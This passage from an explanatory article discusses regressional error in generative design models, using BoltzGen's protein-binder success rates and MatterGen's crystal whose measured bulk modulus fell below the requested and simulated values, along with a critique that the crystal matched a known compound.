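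Success rates for whole projects have a similar limitation. *BoltzGen*, a model for designing proteins that bind to a given target, produced strong binders for 66 per cent of nine new targets, with at most 15 designs tested for each. A target counts as a success if any of its designs binds strongly. If each design had an independent 7 per cent chance of binding strongly, testing 15 per target would be enough to succeed on about 66 per cent of targets. To measure regressional error, a laboratory would have to test a random sample of designs, including unpromising ones, and compare their average measured result with their average predicted result.

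### A crystal that was softer than requested

MatterGen, a Microsoft diffusion model that designs crystals, provides a rare comparison of a requested value with a measured one. Its developers requested four values of bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, and generated 8,192 candidates for each. They filtered these to 75, tried to make four, and succeeded with one.

The requested value for that crystal was 200 gigapascals (GPa). A quantum-mechanical simulation of the predicted structure gave 222 GPa. Laboratory measurements averaged 158 GPa, 21 per cent below the requested value and 29 per cent below the simulation. The developers consider the highest of the four measurements, 169 GPa, the best estimate because the powder sample was probably not fully compact.

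One crystal isn't enough to classify this gap as regressional. Spaces in the powder could account for part of it, and the atoms in the sample were disordered, unlike those in the predicted structure. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* also argues that MatterGen had predicted a compound from its training data. According to this critique, the X-ray measurements match a material known since 1972 that has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while the predicted crystal has twice as much chromium as tantalum. If the critique is right, the measured and simulated values are for different materials.

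A broader check used only simulation. Among the generated crystals, the developers found 101 matches to known compounds that were absent from the training data, and simulated the bulk modulus of 95 of them. The simulated values differed from the requested ones by 23 GPa on average. That average ignores the direction of the errors, so it doesn't show whether the crystals tended to fall short of the requested values. Regressional error would appear as a shortfall that grows as the requested value rises further above the data's average.
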